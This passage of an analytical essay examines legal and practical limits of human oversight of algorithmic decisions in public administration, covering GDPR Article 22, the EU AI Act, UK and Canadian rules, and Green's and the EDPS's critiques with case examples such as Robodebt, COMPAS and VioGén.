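Rotterdam could have produced such an account by changing one fact at a time in a resident's file, as reporters did when they tested its fraud model. It could have told her, for example, whether she would still have been in the high-risk group if her file had said her Dutch was good. This would have shown her which facts affected her score, but not whether the model should have used them.

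The GDPR guarantees this information only for automated decisions. If an agency can show that an official made a real decision, the person may learn less about the score.

### People who never reach the official

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), the legal and computing researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out that a system that works in stages can give some people careful human attention and others none. At the Dutch childcare benefits office, most low-scoring drafts took effect automatically, so an official might never have looked at a draft that awarded a parent too little. The office could still have said truthfully that its staff reviewed decisions.

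Many people whose claims skip human review are better off because they get their money sooner, which makes it harder to say whom Article 22 protects. Binns and Veale ask whether an automated stage is significant because of what it could do to anyone, or only because of what it does to a particular person. If a system can either approve a claim or send it to an investigator, a claimant whose claim it approves may have suffered no harm. She is still protected if the stage's possible effects on anyone count, but she may not be if only its effect on her does.

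An early stage can also limit what the official can decide. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants for a training programme and a caseworker interviews the other 100 to fill 50 places. The caseworker has a real choice among the 100 but can't offer a place to any of the 900. The software's output was therefore the final decision for the 900 and only a preliminary step for the 100.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find clear and consistent answers for staged systems. SCHUFA, decided two years later, makes it easier to treat an early score as a decision, but it does not settle which people in such a system are significantly affected.

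### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, says the Commission wants to drop the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also reads the proposal as a move away from a ban that allows only limited exceptions.

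Member states resisted. The Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (April 2026) presents a compromise that would keep the prohibition and clarify that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. This might help a lender, but it would do little for an agency that grants benefits or visas under a statute.

The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text must wait for the European Parliament's position. White's account of the Council's position does not mention Article 22. The existing article remains in force until the institutions agree on a text.

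### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems used by public bodies as high-risk, including those that help assess eligibility for benefits, examine visa applications or estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. A separate provision requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

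Spain's VioGén system would pass some of these tests more easily than others. Officers fill in the form themselves, so they know the facts behind the risk level. But under the 2025 rules they can only raise the level, so they don't have full power to reverse it. The ministry could argue that this limit is proportionate because wrongly lowering a level could leave a woman without protection. It could also argue that software that adds up fixed weights is not an AI system under the Act.

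Article 14 concerns what an official can do, so a high rate of agreement with the scores would not by itself breach it. An agency could give trained officers a working override, and they might still almost never use it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendments postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, migration and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

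### The ban on predicting individual crime

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

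Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people with arrest records for their risk of being involved in a shooting. A European police force that used such a score to predict who would shoot someone would probably fall under the ban. Even if past arrests are verifiable facts, the exception requires facts about the person's involvement in a particular criminal activity, and an old arrest does not link anyone to a shooting that has not happened.

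If a witness names a man after a shooting and detectives then check his score, the exception may apply because the human assessment already has some factual basis. The exception should not apply if detectives pick him from the list because no witness has come forward. Whether the police acted lawfully could therefore depend on whether they obtained the evidence before the score.

In Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" means without a human decision, so adding an official can take a decision outside the ban. The AI Act bans predicting a person's risk of offending based "solely" on profiling, so an officer's approval does not make such a prediction lawful. This ban largely does not affect maps such as PredPol's, because they predict where crime will happen and do not rate individuals.

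### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

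The Act also allows more automation. An organisation may generally automate a decision only if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and offers human intervention. This general permission doesn't cover decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. An agency that wrongly claims a human made a decision may therefore be denying people these safeguards, even if it could lawfully have automated the decision.

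The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag requests for Universal Credit advances. Employees review flagged requests without knowing about the flag, which is good evidence that a human is meaningfully involved in a refusal. No human is meaningfully involved when the department approves a request automatically. The model therefore selects whose requests are reviewed. If that selection counts as a separate significant decision, the reviewer's independence does not make it human, which is the problem Binns and Veale identified.

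It is harder to judge whether junior visa officers are meaningfully involved in decisions. Their target of 80 decisions a day leaves less than six minutes for each, which a regulator could cite as a sign that their involvement is nominal. However, in Neal's earlier inspection, staff moved 15 percent of non-complex applications to the complex stream, which a regulator could take as a sign of meaningful involvement.

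The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had interpreted the old law similarly. Green quotes its 2020 guidance that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The regulator asked reviewers to weigh a system's recommendation alongside all other available information. It also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system, the decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is a reason to investigate but does not prove that nobody reviewed the cases.

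### Canada's rule for higher-impact decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal agencies' systems, whether they assist officials or replace them. An agency fills in a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, the 2021 wording Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" during the process and a human to make the final decision.

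Canada's visitor visa system would meet the requirement for a human final decision at any level, although the officer takes the eligibility finding from software in routine cases. It is less clear whether the system would provide the required intervention points, since nobody has to intervene on eligibility in those cases. Whether either requirement applies depends on how the agency answered the questionnaire, because a lower level removes both.

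### Can a requirement for oversight make matters worse?

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Ten of the 41 concern criminal risk scores or Allegheny County's screening tool.

None of the seven policies defines "meaningful" precisely. Between them, they suggest that officials should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that the evidence doesn't show that any of these is a reliable safeguard. Officials often override recommendations they should have followed, explanations can make people trust bad advice, and automation bias persists even after training.

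Green also argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a criminal risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If it must never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge.

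Oversight can also shift blame to the person with the least control over the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators made mistakes, but they had not chosen the system.

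These cases show officials and courts using human oversight to defend weak tools, but they do not establish that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise reject. Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot because it could not rule out discrimination, even though an investigator would have examined each flagged application. Agencies without oversight rules might also buy flawed software and defend it another way.

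### Twelve false assumptions

The EDPS reaches similar conclusions about oversight, and sets out 12 assumptions that it considers wrong or misleading:

- **About the technology:** that systems will operate only in the conditions their makers expected, and that they will hand unusual cases to a human.
- **About people and systems together:** that automation does not influence judgement; that a supervised system makes no automated decisions; that operators have the authority to decide; that humans and machines work better together; that operators have suitable ways to override; that transparency and explanations improve oversight; and that oversight can make up for a system's faults.
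- **About people:** that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

Most legal tests omit the last assumption, about intentions. The EDPS cites Robodebt, where it says targets led employees to process debt notices without proper review. An official can have the authority and information to stop a wrong debt but still put the target first.

Some other examples are less convincing. Durham police in England used a tool called HART to estimate people's risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendations. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but does not say whether the officers had evidence that the recommendations were wrong.

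The EDPS's definition of oversight is also stricter than those in law, because it counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. A caseworker who reads every file carefully but makes decisions slightly worse would fail this test, although most lawyers would call her involvement meaningful. The EDPS says that it is not offering a legal interpretation. But it makes the practical proposal that if officials rely heavily on a recommendation, the agency should treat the system as if it operated without them, which would fit well with SCHUFA.

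### Proving that human review works

The strongest evidence for human review comes from the Larimer County trial, which is newer than Green's survey. Teams with a risk score probably protected children better than teams without one, and they did not simply follow it. Green partly judges oversight against what an algorithm achieves alone, and the trial's results are less certain on that comparison. But an agency replacing unaided judgement also needs to know whether its staff do better with the score than without it.

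Human review has a purpose besides accuracy. The GDPR's safeguards let people give their own view and contest an automated decision. An official who listens may learn that a payslip is missing because an employer went bankrupt, which testing on old records would not reveal. This depends on the official having time to listen and the power to act on what they learn.

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, for example by having officials make a preliminary decision before they see the score, as teams in Douglas County did. But he sees a basic difficulty in asking people to supervise a system that an agency bought because it predicts better than they do. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Supervision is easier when the official has information that the model lacks, as child protection teams do when they hear the current allegation.

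He would make agencies justify a system before they use it, starting by showing that an algorithm suits the decision at all. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, but a trustworthy algorithm could do most of the deciding when little discretion is needed. In cases between these two, people would remain in charge unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm helped them. He would prohibit some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the system was.

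An agency that wanted officials to oversee the algorithm would then have to test whether they could. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then experiments with practitioners, and then monitoring after launch. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. None of the policies he surveyed required a pre-launch test of how people and the algorithm work together.

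The tests might not predict what happens in practice, because people in a laboratory don't face daily targets or blame for a child's death. A limited launch with randomly assigned cases would be more informative, but it would expose real people to a system that the agency has not yet shown to be safe. Small agencies might also lack the money for such a trial, or enough cases to detect an effect.

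Green's procedure also requires an agency to justify a new system, but not the existing methods of the officials it would assist. When Amsterdam abandoned its model, applications went back to caseworkers whose own decisions had shown bias. Green argues that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the status quo, because an agency can pursue other reforms. But an agency that kept its caseworkers' existing methods would not have to pass his tests.
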